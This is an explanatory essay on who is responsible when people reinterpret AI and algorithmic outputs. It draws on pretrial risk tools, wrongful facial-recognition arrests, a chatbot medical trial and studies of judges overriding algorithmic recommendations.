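# Accountability for AI-informed decisions when people reinterpret the output

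## From an AI output to a human decision

Many organisations use artificial intelligence to inform decisions about people but leave the decision itself to a person. A court, for example, uses a program to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing. Banks, hospitals and landlords do something similar with loans, scans and rental applications. The program produces an output, which may be a probability, a category, a recommendation or a passage of text, and a person then works out what it means and acts. That person sometimes takes the output to mean more, less or something other than it did, which raises the question of who is responsible for the outcome.

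Pretrial release in the United States is a convenient first example because researchers have documented its tools closely. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. These hearings last two to five minutes, according to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), and most courts now use a risk assessment tool in them. One of the best known is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the Laura and John Arnold Foundation developed in 2013. The PSA is AI only in a loose sense. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on such tools, notes that most of them rest on older statistical methods, and that the PSA's weights for its nine factors appear to come from a simple regression with the results rounded to whole numbers. This difference matters little for the problem of how a judge interprets the output.

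### Prediction and decision

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish prediction from decision. *Y* is the event of interest, such as rearrest before trial, and *X* is the facts on record (age, charges, criminal history). The machine has only *X*, so its prediction is a function *f*(*X*). A judge has *X* and also *U*, facts about the case that no database holds, such as a show of remorse or a gang tattoo. The judge also takes in noise, *ε*, which includes the defendant's manner, the judge's own tiredness and anything vivid that carries little information about *Y*. The judge's prediction is therefore *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*). The decision, *D*, involves more than prediction, since a judge passing sentence may think a new offence unlikely and still choose prison as retribution.

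Since *U* and *ε* both affect the decision through the judge, nobody can tell from a single disagreement with the tool whether the judge corrected it or reacted to something irrelevant. A good prediction *f*(*X*) also doesn't guarantee a good decision *D*. A tool may predict better than judges when tested alone but not improve their decisions when they use it as advice.

Four parties are involved between an AI output and a human decision. The developer builds the system. The deployer is the organisation that puts it into use, here a county or its courts. The user is the person who reads the output, here the judge, and the affected person is the one the decision is about, here the defendant. In real courts, these roles can overlap. The *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, an initiative that supports courts using the PSA, advises each jurisdiction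 to have a local team that includes judges write the table that turns scores into release conditions. The Orleans Parish Criminal District Court's *Public Safety Assessment Bench Card* (2024) describes the New Orleans table as developed "specifically for and by judicial officers". A judge there who disclaims responsibility for the table's suggestion may therefore have helped write the table, or her colleagues may have.

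### A bail example

In a hypothetical case, police arrest a 24-year-old man for shoplifting. He has two prior misdemeanor convictions, one missed court date and another pending charge. A model uses these facts to estimate a 35% chance that he will be rearrested before trial. The software's cut-off for its top category is 30%, so the judge's report shows "high risk" without the number. County policy pairs "high risk" with detention, and the report also shows "detention recommended". The judge takes this to mean that the man is dangerous, and she jails him until trial.

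| Stage | In the example | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Past records of defendants whom courts released | The developer, from records that police and courts made |
| Prediction | 35% chance of rearrest for any offence | The developer |
| Label | "High risk" | The developer, who set the cut-off at 30% |
| Recommendation | Detention | The deployer, through county policy |
| Reading | "Dangerous" | The user |
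| Decision | Jail until trial | The user, within limits that legislators set |
| Result | The man loses his job | Nobody in particular; it follows from the decision |

The 35% describes a group. Of every hundred past defendants with his recorded facts, police rearrested about 35 before trial. *Making Sense of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, an article for defense lawyers in The Champion, stresses that the figure can't show whether he resembles those 35 or the other 65. The figure also measures arrests rather than crimes. The article suggests that the tools may predict the behavior of law enforcement, because so much affects whether police detect an offence and arrest someone for it.

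The rate attached to a risk score reflects the places that supplied the data. According to The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray*, police rearrested 55% of the people in the PSA's development data who had the top score for new criminal activity. In Cook County, Illinois, prosecutors brought new charges against only 24% of released people who had that score. Rearrests and new charges are different measures, which may account for part of the gap. Still, a county that adopts a tool from elsewhere does not know what its scores mean locally until it has measured outcomes in its own cases.

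Labelling a risk "high" or "low" requires a judgement about where to set the cut-off. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi ask whether a 35% risk should count as high, and they treat the choice of cut-off as normative, so more data would not settle it. Two real tables both favour release for a defendant with the same scores, but they classify the risk differently. In California, the Superior Court of Calaveras County's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* shows an arrest score of 4 as "68% likely arrest free", a 32% risk, which is close to that of the man in the example. Together with an appearance score of 2, it puts a defendant in Level 1, "Low", where the court adds only reminders of court dates to the statutory conditions. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* places the same pair of scores at Risk Level 3 out of 5, with a meeting and a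 phone call every month.

The recommendation adds a different value judgement, which a prediction cannot supply, about whether a 35% risk of rearrest justifies taking away someone's liberty. Early users of the PSA attached a framework that matched scores and charges to a recommended decision. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research now urges courts, in *Responsible Use of the PSA*, to abandon that framework and keep recommendations of detention out of their tables. The invented county therefore goes against the advice of a leading tool's backers, but its practice is not unusual. The Champion reported that most tools gave judges either a recommendation or a label such as "high risk", without the underlying probability.

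The prediction also doesn't match the legal test. The United States Code's *Release and Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings* (2024) requires a federal judge who orders detention after a hearing to find that no condition or combination of conditions will reasonably assure the defendant's appearance and other people's safety. Facts that support a finding of danger need clear and convincing evidence. Risk tools instead estimate what will happen if the court imposes no conditions. A judge who sees a 35% risk without conditions still doesn't know how a curfew or a monthly check-in would change it.

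"Dangerous" is the judge's own interpretation. The 35% covers rearrest for any offense, including another shop theft, and violence is much rarer. According to The Champion, even among people given the PSA's special violence flag, police rearrested only about 9% to 11% on a violent charge within six months. The term "high risk" was easy for the judge to misinterpret. In *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023) asked judges and probation staff how likely a high-risk youth was to reoffend, and the answers ranged from 0% to 90%.

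Automation bias is a separate failing: the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other available evidence contradicts it. Suppose the man's employer comes to court and confirms his job and address, the police account mentions no force or threat, and the judge jails him anyway because the report recommends it. She may understand the 35% perfectly well. Her fault lies in the weight she gives the recommendation, whereas the judge who reads "dangerous" into "high risk" has mistaken its meaning, and could do so even while overriding it. (Field studies of real courts, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi read them, show little sign of over-reliance.)

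A judge normally has such other evidence. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes what a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, received during the first randomised field trial of a pretrial tool. Court staff supplied a printout of the PSA scores, a recommendation, and the age and criminal-history facts behind them. The judge also had a police officer's affidavit about the incident. The defense attorney sometimes described the arrestee's work, family and time in the community, and the prosecutor sometimes added details about the arrest. The judge could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation. In the framework's terms, the printout contained *X* and a version of *f*(*X*), while the lawyers and the affidavit supplied much of *U* and no doubt some *ε*.

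If the judge releases the man and police arrest him again, everyone can see the mistake. If she jails him, nobody can observe whether he would have stayed out of trouble, so a needless detention looks just like a necessary one. The Champion article says that officials face a public backlash when a release goes wrong but rarely face consequences for a wrongful detention. A defendant can lose a job, a home or custody of a child after forty-eight hours in jail.

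### Three kinds of responsibility

If the detention was a mistake, asking who is responsible for it raises at least three questions, about moral responsibility, accountability and liability. A person is morally responsible for an outcome if they can rightly be praised or blamed for it. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and defend what he or she did, and the forum may ask questions, judge the answers and attach consequences to them. Liability is a legal duty to bear the cost of a harm, or a penalty for it. A person can have any one of these without the others.

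If the judge skimmed the report and jailed a man because of a word she had not stopped to understand, she seems open to blame. She may also be accountable. In a federal court she would have to give written findings and reasons for the detention, as the law firm Goldstein & Orr notes, and the defendant could seek review of her order. But he could not win damages from her. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), an Indiana judge had approved a mother's petition to sterilise her 15-year-old daughter on the day it arrived, without a hearing. The Supreme Court held him immune from damages, because a judge keeps that immunity even for mistaken or malicious acts and loses it only in the "clear absence of all jurisdiction". Justice Stewart, dissenting, recalled that one reason for the immunity is that an appeal can correct a judge's errors. The girl, who believed that she was having her appendix out, had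 no chance to appeal, so the judge had immunity without the accountability that should have accompanied it.

Someone at the developer might be blameworthy without being accountable or liable. For example, an engineer might have set the cut-off at 30% while knowing that judges would take the label as a warning of violence. The Champion article reports that validation studies generally do not disclose how a tool's designers decide which levels count as high. If nobody outside the company knows that the engineer made a choice, no forum will call the engineer to explain it.

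A lawsuit against the developer may fail too. In *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie* (2020), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a claim against the Arnold foundation by a woman whose son was allegedly killed by a man whom a New Jersey court had released days earlier. She argued that the PSA was a defective product. The court held that it was not a "product" under the state's product liability law, because the foundation did not distribute it commercially and a formula is neither tangible property nor anything like it. The opinion sets no binding precedent and deals with one state's statute. The trial judge had also remarked that the PSA "merely informs a judge's decision", according to Arnold Ventures' *Federal Lawsuit Challenging New Jersey Bail Reform Dismissed* (2019). Where this ruling and judicial immunity both apply, the judge is immune and the developer is not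 liable under product liability law.

The same New Jersey statute allows liability without blame. Under its rule of strict liability, a manufacturer pays for the harm its defective product causes even if it took every reasonable care. If the court had counted the PSA as a product, and Rodgers had proved that it was defective and that the defect was connected to the killing, the foundation could have owed her damages even if its work was careful and well-meant.

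Accountability without blame is probably the most familiar combination to anyone who has run a public office. Suppose the county in the example appoints a new head of pretrial services, who inherits the rule that pairs "high risk" with detention. A month later, the county board summons her to explain why a shoplifter spent six weeks in jail, and it may cut her budget if her answer is poor. She has to answer for the rule even though she did not write it and may already have been trying to change it.

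## What it means to reinterpret an AI output

A user reinterprets an output by giving it a meaning, weight or purpose different from what its makers intended. An output's meaning is the information it gives, such as a 35% chance of rearrest. Its weight is how much it should count in the decision, and its purpose is the decision it was made to inform. A user can get one of these wrong and still get the others right. The judge in the bail example got the meaning wrong when she took "high risk" to mean "dangerous". Another judge might understand the figure but treat it as settling the case, which changes its weight, or use it to choose a prison sentence, which changes its purpose.

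An output's intended meaning, weight and purpose are usually written down in the developer's documentation, the deployer's policy or the output itself. These sources sometimes conflict. In the bail example, the PSA's backers and the county disagree about using the score to recommend detention. A judge there who reads "detention recommended" as a recommendation of detention isn't reinterpreting the output, because the county, as the deployer, had already changed what the score was for.

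Reinterpreting an output is sometimes justified. A vendor may overstate what its product can do, and a user who gives the output less weight than the vendor recommends may be right. A judge in Cook County, for instance, would have had some reason to give the PSA's top score less weight than its development data seemed to support.

### The forms it takes

| Form | What the user does | Example with a bail report |
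|---|---|---|
| Reading a tentative output as a verdict | Takes an estimate or a lead as an established fact | The judge takes a 35% risk to mean that the man will reoffend |
| Discounting | Gives the output less weight than its makers intended | The judge puts every report aside after a glance |
| Selective following | Gives the same output different weight for different people | The judge follows "release recommended" only for defendants from her own town |
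| Repurposing | Uses the output to answer a question it was not built for | The judge uses a pretrial score to set the length of a sentence |
| Filling in | Adds a detail that the text left open and treats it as part of the output | The report reads "monitoring advised", and the judge takes this to mean an ankle monitor |

An observer can detect selective following only across many decisions, because each one on its own looks like an ordinary acceptance or rejection of the advice.

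When an AI's output is prose, readers have to fill in some details themselves. If a chatbot replies "see a doctor soon", the reader must decide whether "soon" means tonight or next week. The reader reinterprets the text only by treating that addition as part of it, for example by telling a spouse that the chatbot advised waiting until Monday.

*When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (Jing, 2026), a philosophical paper about texts written with generative AI, describes something close to reading a tentative output as a verdict. In what Jing calls "standing substitution", a result that is sound within its limits becomes the main support for a stronger claim, although nobody has added evidence to match and people no longer observe the original limits. Jing says a warranted step from the limited result to a stronger claim requires comparable new material, independent review and an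 argument connecting the two. Jing had humanistic scholarship in mind, but the distinction suits police work rather well, since a detective's job is to turn leads into stronger claims. Whether a detective's stronger claim is warranted depends on what the detective added to the lead.

### Acceptance, override and misuse

A user who accepts an output without reinterpreting it keeps its intended meaning, weight and purpose. If the output is wrong, the decision may be wrong too, but the error came from the system or its data.

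In a reasoned override, the user gives the output its due weight but decides against it because of other evidence, such as an employer confirming in court that the defendant has a job. Discounting can produce the same decision, and one way to tell the two apart is to ask the judge for her reason. If she mentions the job, she has overridden the recommendation. She has discounted it if she says that she never pays attention to the printout or, perhaps with good reason, that the tool does badly with shoplifters.

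People may give an output too much weight because of automation bias or because nobody told them what the output was. British police inspectors described the second problem in a November 2026 report on searches of stored images, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Some investigators did not know that a facial recognition result was intelligence rather than evidence, or that they had to make further enquiries before acting on it.

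Someone who sincerely reinterprets an output believes it supports the decision, whereas someone who deliberately misuses it knows that it doesn't, or that the rules forbid the use, and uses it anyway. A New York case shows how misuse could occur without any misreading. The Legal Aid Society's *Violations of NYPD’s Facial Recognition Policies* (2025), an account by public defenders, describes how a city fire marshal ran a photograph of a protester through his department's facial recognition system in June 2024 and emailed the matches to a police detective. Police policy did not permit such a wide search, and the judge observed that the fire department had done "what the NYPD could not". Nothing suggests that the detective misunderstood the matches, but if he knew that his own department's policy ruled out such a search, he was evading a rule.

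### A lead that became an identification

Police use facial recognition when they have a picture of a suspect but no name. A New York Times (2025) article about a wrongful arrest describes how this works in New York. An investigator uploads a still from a surveillance video. The software converts the contours of the face into data points and searches stored photographs for the statistically most similar faces. A human examiner then picks the best candidate. The result is therefore a judgement that two faces look alike. If the culprit's photograph is not in the database, one candidate will still be the most similar, but all of the candidates will be the wrong person.

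In February 2025 a woman reported that a delivery man had exposed himself to her in the Manhattan apartment building she cleaned. She said he was an Amazon worker she had seen around the area before, about 5 feet 6 inches tall and 160 pounds. The police unit that normally runs facial recognition searches found no match, according to the Legal Aid Society. A few hours later, a unit in the Intelligence Division named Trevis Williams as a match. He was 6 feet 2 inches tall and weighed 230 pounds. His mug shot was on file because police had arrested him a week before the incident, in a case that a court dismissed in March.

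The examiner's report described Williams as only a "possible match" and cautioned that this alone was "not probable cause to arrest". Detectives put his photograph in a lineup with five others, all of Black men with dreadlocks and facial hair, and the woman picked him. Police arrested him in April. He told them that he had been at his job in Connecticut and had started delivering for Amazon only on April 1. When a detective asked what would happen if he pulled the employment records, Williams urged him to do it. They charged him the next day, despite the difference of eight inches in height and seventy pounds in weight. They had not asked Amazon who delivered to the building, though the company said it would have cooperated. Williams spent more than two days in jail. His lawyers later found phone data that put him about 12 miles away at the time of the crime, and the case was dismissed in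 July.

The department maintains it never relied on the match alone. Its spokesman told The New York Times that the police had probable cause only after the victim identified Williams, and that the investigation also included the questioning and his work history at Amazon. If so, the officers accepted the report as the lead it was, and then took what Jing would call a warranted step.

But the lineup added little. The search had already looked for the face most like the one in the video, so the police showed the woman a man they had selected for resembling the culprit. By picking him, she mostly confirmed the resemblance. Her choice had some independent value, since she had seen the culprit more than once, but photographs of faces could not show her that Williams was eight inches too tall. Detroit, unlike New York, now has a rule that addresses this problem. A legal settlement, described in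 the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy*, bars the city's police from holding a lineup based solely on a facial recognition lead, without independent and reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime.

The New York officers followed the wording of the caution by waiting for the witness before making an arrest. But in practice they still treated the match as an identification. The lineup depended on the match, and the officers did not make the enquiries that could have shown it to be wrong.

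In the case of Angela Lipps, whom police arrested in Tennessee in July 2025, police misjudged what an AI output meant as well as how much weight it deserved. A woman had used a fake ID in a series of bank frauds around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph on the ID through their own software, which led them to Lipps. According to TheBlaze, their chief called the result "a potential suspect with similar features" and described it as intelligence that his department shared. Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that the search had also covered surveillance photographs of the woman in the banks, as Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, admitted in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). The assumption mattered because a match to the photograph on a fake ID may show whose face is on the card, but not who was carrying it.

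Lipps's lawyers said that officers knew she lived in Tennessee, but the lawyers had seen no sign that anyone checked whether she had travelled to North Dakota, according to KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026). Her public defender told KFGO that the police did little more than compare her Facebook pictures with the woman in the video. *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (Coen, 2026) reproduces a police timeline in which the case went to prosecutors on June 2. The only interview with Lipps it lists was on December 19, four days before she left jail. Bank records had placed her in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. Some of her months in custody in Tennessee were for alleged probation violations in an unrelated matter. West Fargo's detectives had the same match but charged nobody over the incident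 in their own city because they did not have enough evidence.

Zibolski had at first defended the arrest by saying that a prosecutor and a judge had both reviewed the case for probable cause. Such reviews do little to prevent this kind of error. A reviewer who reads that software linked a suspect to a fraud has no reason to ask which photograph was used in the search unless the detective explains it, and Fargo's detectives were themselves wrong about which one was used.

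Whether this was reinterpretation or misuse depends on what the detectives believed. Zibolski found no sign of malicious or intentional conduct and attributed the errors to "a lack of knowledge or maybe an oversight". Lipps alleges in her lawsuit that the police knew they should not charge anyone on facial recognition alone, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). The city denies all her allegations and has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

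Two other lawsuits make similar claims, which have not yet been tested at trial. In Florence, Kentucky, police policy allegedly treated face recognition matches as leads only, but a detective is accused of relying on one to arrest the wrong man for check fraud. A federal judge let that suit proceed in November 2026, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). In Florida, the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that an officer took a match for "a near-certain identification" of a Mr. Dillon and left evidence in his favour out of the warrant application. The suspect was supposedly a regular at a McDonald's more than 300 miles from Dillon's home. Taking the match as near-certain would be a reinterpretation, and knowingly leaving out the contrary evidence would be misuse, so the same arrest could involve both.

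### Chatbots and missing facts

People can make poor decisions with AI without reinterpreting its output, as a medical trial by Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues illustrates. Nature Medicine published the trial in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. (LLMs, or large language models, are the systems behind chatbots.) According to Adlam's *LLM chatbots look smart in tests*, the researchers tested 1,298 adults in the UK on ten medical scenarios written by doctors. They assigned some participants to consult one of three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and told the others to use whatever sources they would normally use.

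The models did much better alone than people did with their help. Such models now get near-perfect results in tests of medical knowledge, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, but in the trial the collaboration with real users failed. EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?* reports that neither simulated patients nor high benchmark scores predicted how poorly people would do. Newer models have since replaced the three in the trial, and a model that asks better questions might get more information from its users, so the size of the gap may have changed.

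The researchers read 30 of the conversations to see what had gone wrong. Participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes produced misleading or incorrect information, according to Nature Asia (2026).

Suppose a man has chest pain and his leg swelled up after a long flight, which can point to a blood clot. He tells a chatbot about both, and it replies that he may have a clot and should get urgent care. If he takes this as a routine disclaimer, he has reinterpreted the output. If he instead mentions only the chest pain, and stays at home because the chatbot suggests a strained muscle, he has not reinterpreted anything. He has understood the answer and given it ordinary weight, but his question left out the swollen leg. If he mentions the leg and the chatbot wrongly dismisses it, he has accepted a bad output rather than reinterpreted it.

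A low score for people and chatbots together doesn't show which of these failures occurred. To isolate reinterpretation, researchers have to compare the replies with what users concluded from them. The failures also need different fixes. Clearer wording might help the man who took the warning for a disclaimer, but it wouldn't help the man who never mentioned his leg.

The Fargo detectives' mistake looks similar to the first man's, because in both cases the output answered a different question from the one that mattered. But the detectives falsely believed that the search had taken account of the surveillance photographs, while the man had no false belief about what the chatbot's answer was based on and just didn't think of his leg. If every answer to an incomplete description counted as a reinterpretation, nearly every use of a chatbot would be one, since no patient describes everything.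 It makes more sense to count only cases in which the user believes the output reflects something it does not.

### Judging a reading by its outcome

Some outputs have no single correct reading. *Redistributing Voice and Responsibility* (Sim and Choo, 2026) discusses AI systems for advance care planning, in which people record what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. Relatives and doctors interpret these wishes later, often in a crisis. People who tried prototypes asked whether the system would make their decision or the right decision, and they were wary of any system that seemed to improve on what they had told it. Sim and Choo warn that users may come to see such a system as an authority even though nobody gave it that role.

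Suppose a woman has told such a system that she never wants to "live on machines". Years later she has pneumonia, and her doctors propose three days on a ventilator, with a good chance of recovery. Her son thinks her recorded wish rules this out. Her daughter thinks it rules out only permanent dependence. Both readings fit her words, but a cousin who took them as a request for all possible treatment would be plainly wrong. The son and daughter are both interpreting the record, and either would be reinterpreting it if they told the doctors that it settles the matter.

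A fairer test of the daughter's and son's readings of their mother's wish than what happens to her is how each of them arrived at a reading, for example whether they looked at her other recorded answers or asked the doctor who had discussed the question with her. Even if the daughter gets her way and the mother recovers and is grateful, the mother may have meant exactly what her son thought and changed her mind when she woke up. Her death on the ventilator wouldn't have proved the son right either.

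A user can also make the right decision by misreading a wrong output. Suppose a clerk attaches another man's convictions to a defendant's file, and the tool puts the defendant in Level 5, the highest risk, when he belongs in Level 1. The judge has just moved from a county where Level 5 is the lowest risk, so she misreads the output and releases him. Her mistake cancels out the clerk's, and the defendant comes to every hearing.

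Suppose the tool has only two labels, "high" and "low", and assigns the correct one 80% of the time. A judge who reads the labels backwards will be wrong about the risk in 80% of her cases and right in the other 20%. The man with the mixed-up file is one of the 20%, so he has no grounds for complaint, but the next defendant might. Nobody could tell from the result of his case alone whether the judge had misread the label or had noticed the clerk's error and overridden the score.

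The reverse mistake is to infer a misreading from a bad result. A judge who releases ten people, each with a 10% risk of rearrest, should expect about one to be arrested again, even if she understood every report perfectly. A good result can also hide weak reasoning. If the man in the New York lineup had been the culprit, the witness's choice would have added no more to the search result than it did for Williams, but probably nobody would have looked into it.

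## When human reinterpretation improves decisions and when it harms them

Thousands of cases together can show whether users as a group decide better or worse than the system would have alone, which affects who should be accountable. Courts have accepted risk tools partly because judges stay free to depart from them. A judge who does so can defend herself more easily if departures like hers usually improve decisions. If they usually make decisions worse, her critics may also want an explanation from whoever gave her that freedom.

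Most of the evidence concerns overrides, because court records show both the recommendation and the decision but rarely how the judge interpreted the recommendation. A count of overrides therefore combines careful judgments, misreadings, and decisions by judges who never looked at the report.

### Lenient advice that judges set aside

Kentucky has used algorithms to assess defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*. The state later made risk assessment mandatory. If judges had then followed the recommendations in every case, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points, according to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018). It rose by only four points, from 63% to 67%.

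Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* separates the effect of advice from that of prediction by studying Kentucky, which added recommendations to a system that already produced risk scores. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40%, perhaps because it shielded judges from blame if a release went wrong. But judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk, so the advice widened the racial gap in lenient bail.

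*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes an earlier study of a racial gap that grew after a risk tool was introduced. The study traced the growth partly to judges overriding the tool more often for Black defendants, and partly to judges in whiter counties complying with it more. The growing gap looks like selective following, but a statewide gap can also arise from differences between counties, without any judge following the tool selectively.

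The second cause can have a large effect. Suppose judges in one county follow 90% of lenient recommendations, judges in another follow 50%, and none of them considers race. The first county has 80 white and 20 Black low-risk defendants, and the second has 20 white and 80 Black. Of the hundred white defendants, 82 get leniency, compared with 58 of the hundred Black defendants. Nobody could fairly accuse any of these judges of treating two people differently. But the state's court administrators might still have to explain why leniency depended so much on the county, and only someone with records from both counties would notice the problem.

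Courts in Prince William County, Virginia, set aside lenient advice on a larger scale. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells, 2023) examined 1,990 cases from 2016 to 2019. The state's pretrial tool recommended detention for 13.0% of these defendants, but the courts detained 52.2%, so they must have detained at least 45% of those the tool would have released.

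Hochstedler Webb and her co-authors estimate the rate of wrongful detention at 39.7% for white defendants and 51.4% for Black defendants. A detention counts as wrongful if the person, if released, would have come to court and committed no new offence. The data contained no record of new offences or missed hearings, so the accuracy of these percentages depends on the statistical model the researchers used to infer how defendants would have behaved. The model treats the tool's advice and the judge's decision as two imperfect signs of that behaviour.

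### Young defendants in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using risk scores when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies. The state wanted to divert many low-risk offenders from jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off for diversion. The two groups had nearly the same risk, but judges received different advice about them. Those who just qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

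Judges took the risk assessment tool into account, but they diverted fewer than half of the people it recommended for diversion. They gave longer sentences to defendants with high risk scores and shorter ones to those with low scores, so the overall incarceration rate did not change. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

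Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all helped to predict departures from the advice. Black defendants received longer sentences than the advice alone would explain, while the other characteristics were associated with leniency.

Judges' treatment of young defendants is the clearest example of how they soften a tool's effect. Young people reoffend more, so they get high scores, and a court that follows the scores will lock up more of them. Stevenson and Doleac measured how the tool changed the treatment of young defendants relative to older ones, then simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation.

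| Change for young defendants, relative to older ones | What happened | With full compliance (simulated) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of incarceration | Up 4 percentage points | Up 15 percentage points |
| Sentence length | Up 12% | Up 53% |

Young defendants still ended up worse off than before the tool arrived, but far less so than if judges had obeyed it.

Whether this is an improvement depends on what a sentence is for. If the aim is to prevent crime by locking up the people most likely to reoffend, the judges' leniency toward young defendants was a serious mistake, because age is one of the best predictors of reoffending. But sentencing judges also consider blame, and courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. A judge who knows that a 19-year-old will probably reoffend and still gives him probation may have understood the score perfectly. In the published version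 of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) say that the departures suggest "alternative objectives", and they again report no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

Judges' freedom to depart from the tool's recommendations protected young defendants, but it also left room for unequal treatment by race. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool widened racial gaps statewide, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. The gaps did widen in the courts where the tool seemed to have the most influence. Black defendants had higher scores, and judges were more likely to be lenient towards white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same high score.

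Banning departures might not have fixed this. In the simulations, full compliance would have removed most of the protection for young people. It might also have slightly increased racial disparities, although that result was not robust.

A second Virginia tool, for sex offences, could only authorise longer sentences for high-risk offenders, yet incarceration rates and sentence lengths both fell after its introduction, which its designers did not want. Stevenson and Doleac considered whether the scores had persuaded judges that sex offenders were less dangerous than they had thought, but found this explanation unsatisfying because the tool only ranked offenders against each other and gave no probability of reoffending. But a judge could easily mistake a low rank for a low risk. If that happened, judges reinterpreted the output in the defendants' favour, and the records would not show this.

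### Bail judges compared with an algorithm

Bail is a better setting for testing whether judges predict well, because the law may allow them to pursue fewer aims. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The law there allowed bail judges to consider only the risk of pretrial misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. An algorithm scored that risk and recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of those to release.

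Comparing judges by their misconduct rates alone would be unfair to the lenient ones, who may release riskier people. Angelova and colleagues instead compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of her defendants, they asked how the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have behaved. The effect of judge *j*'s discretion is then

Δ*M*<sub>*j*</sub> = *M*<sub>*j*</sub> − *M*<sub>*s*(*j*)</sub>

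where *M*<sub>*j*</sub> is the misconduct rate among the people she released, and *M*<sub>*s*(*j*)</sub> is the rate among the people the algorithm would have released in the same number. A positive result means that her discretion made decisions less accurate. A judge who disagrees with the algorithm only about how many people to release gets a result of zero.

Nobody can observe *M*<sub>*s*(*j*)</sub> directly, because the algorithm would have released some of the people whom the judge jailed. Researchers can't assume that these people would have behaved like released defendants with the same scores, because the judge may have jailed them for a good reason that the score doesn't reflect.

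Angelova and colleagues used differences between judges to estimate the misconduct rate for all defendants, including those who were jailed. Judges worked in rotating shifts, so defendants arrested at the same time and place got a strict or a lenient judge more or less by chance. A very lenient judge releases nearly all defendants below a certain risk score, so the misconduct rate among those she releases is close to the true rate for the whole group, including the kind of people stricter judges jail. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. They then extended a line through the points to a 100% release rate to estimate the misconduct rate for the whole group, and did the same at other risk scores.

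The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes that every jailed defendant would have behaved well if released or that every one would have offended or missed court.

In an earlier version of their study, Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of judges underperformed the algorithm when they overrode it, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The judges' discretion raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, and the researchers calculated that automating the decisions at the same release rates would have prevented about 300 incidents a year. They also estimated that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random, although the standard error was 14 points. The version that the Review of Economic Studies published in 2025 keeps the main finding that 90%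 of judges underperformed the algorithm when they overrode it.

A simpler pair of numbers supports the comparison with random choice. About 15.9% of the people the judges released missed court or faced a new arrest. If the judges had released everyone, the estimated rate would have been 14.7%. This suggests that the people they jailed were slightly safer, on average, than the people they released. The 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, so there may be no true difference, but even then the judges would have failed overall to pick out the riskier defendants.

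The judges may have been trying to do something else, as Virginia's sentencing judges perhaps were. A bail judge might worry about violence and not much about missed hearings. When Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse. In case judges were favouring one group of defendants, they also analysed defendants separately by race, age, education and seriousness of charge. In each group, at least 74% of judges did worse. A judge could still have had some aim that these checks missed, but the law did not permit her to pursue it.

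The 90% figure describes one city and one tool, and the Dane County trial of the PSA had the opposite result. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) compared the PSA's recommendations there with the decisions of judges who didn't see them. The recommendations had the higher error rate and were unnecessarily harsh in imposing cash bail. The same kind of override may therefore harm or improve decisions depending on whether the tool is good or harsh, so an override can't be assessed without knowing how well the tool works locally.

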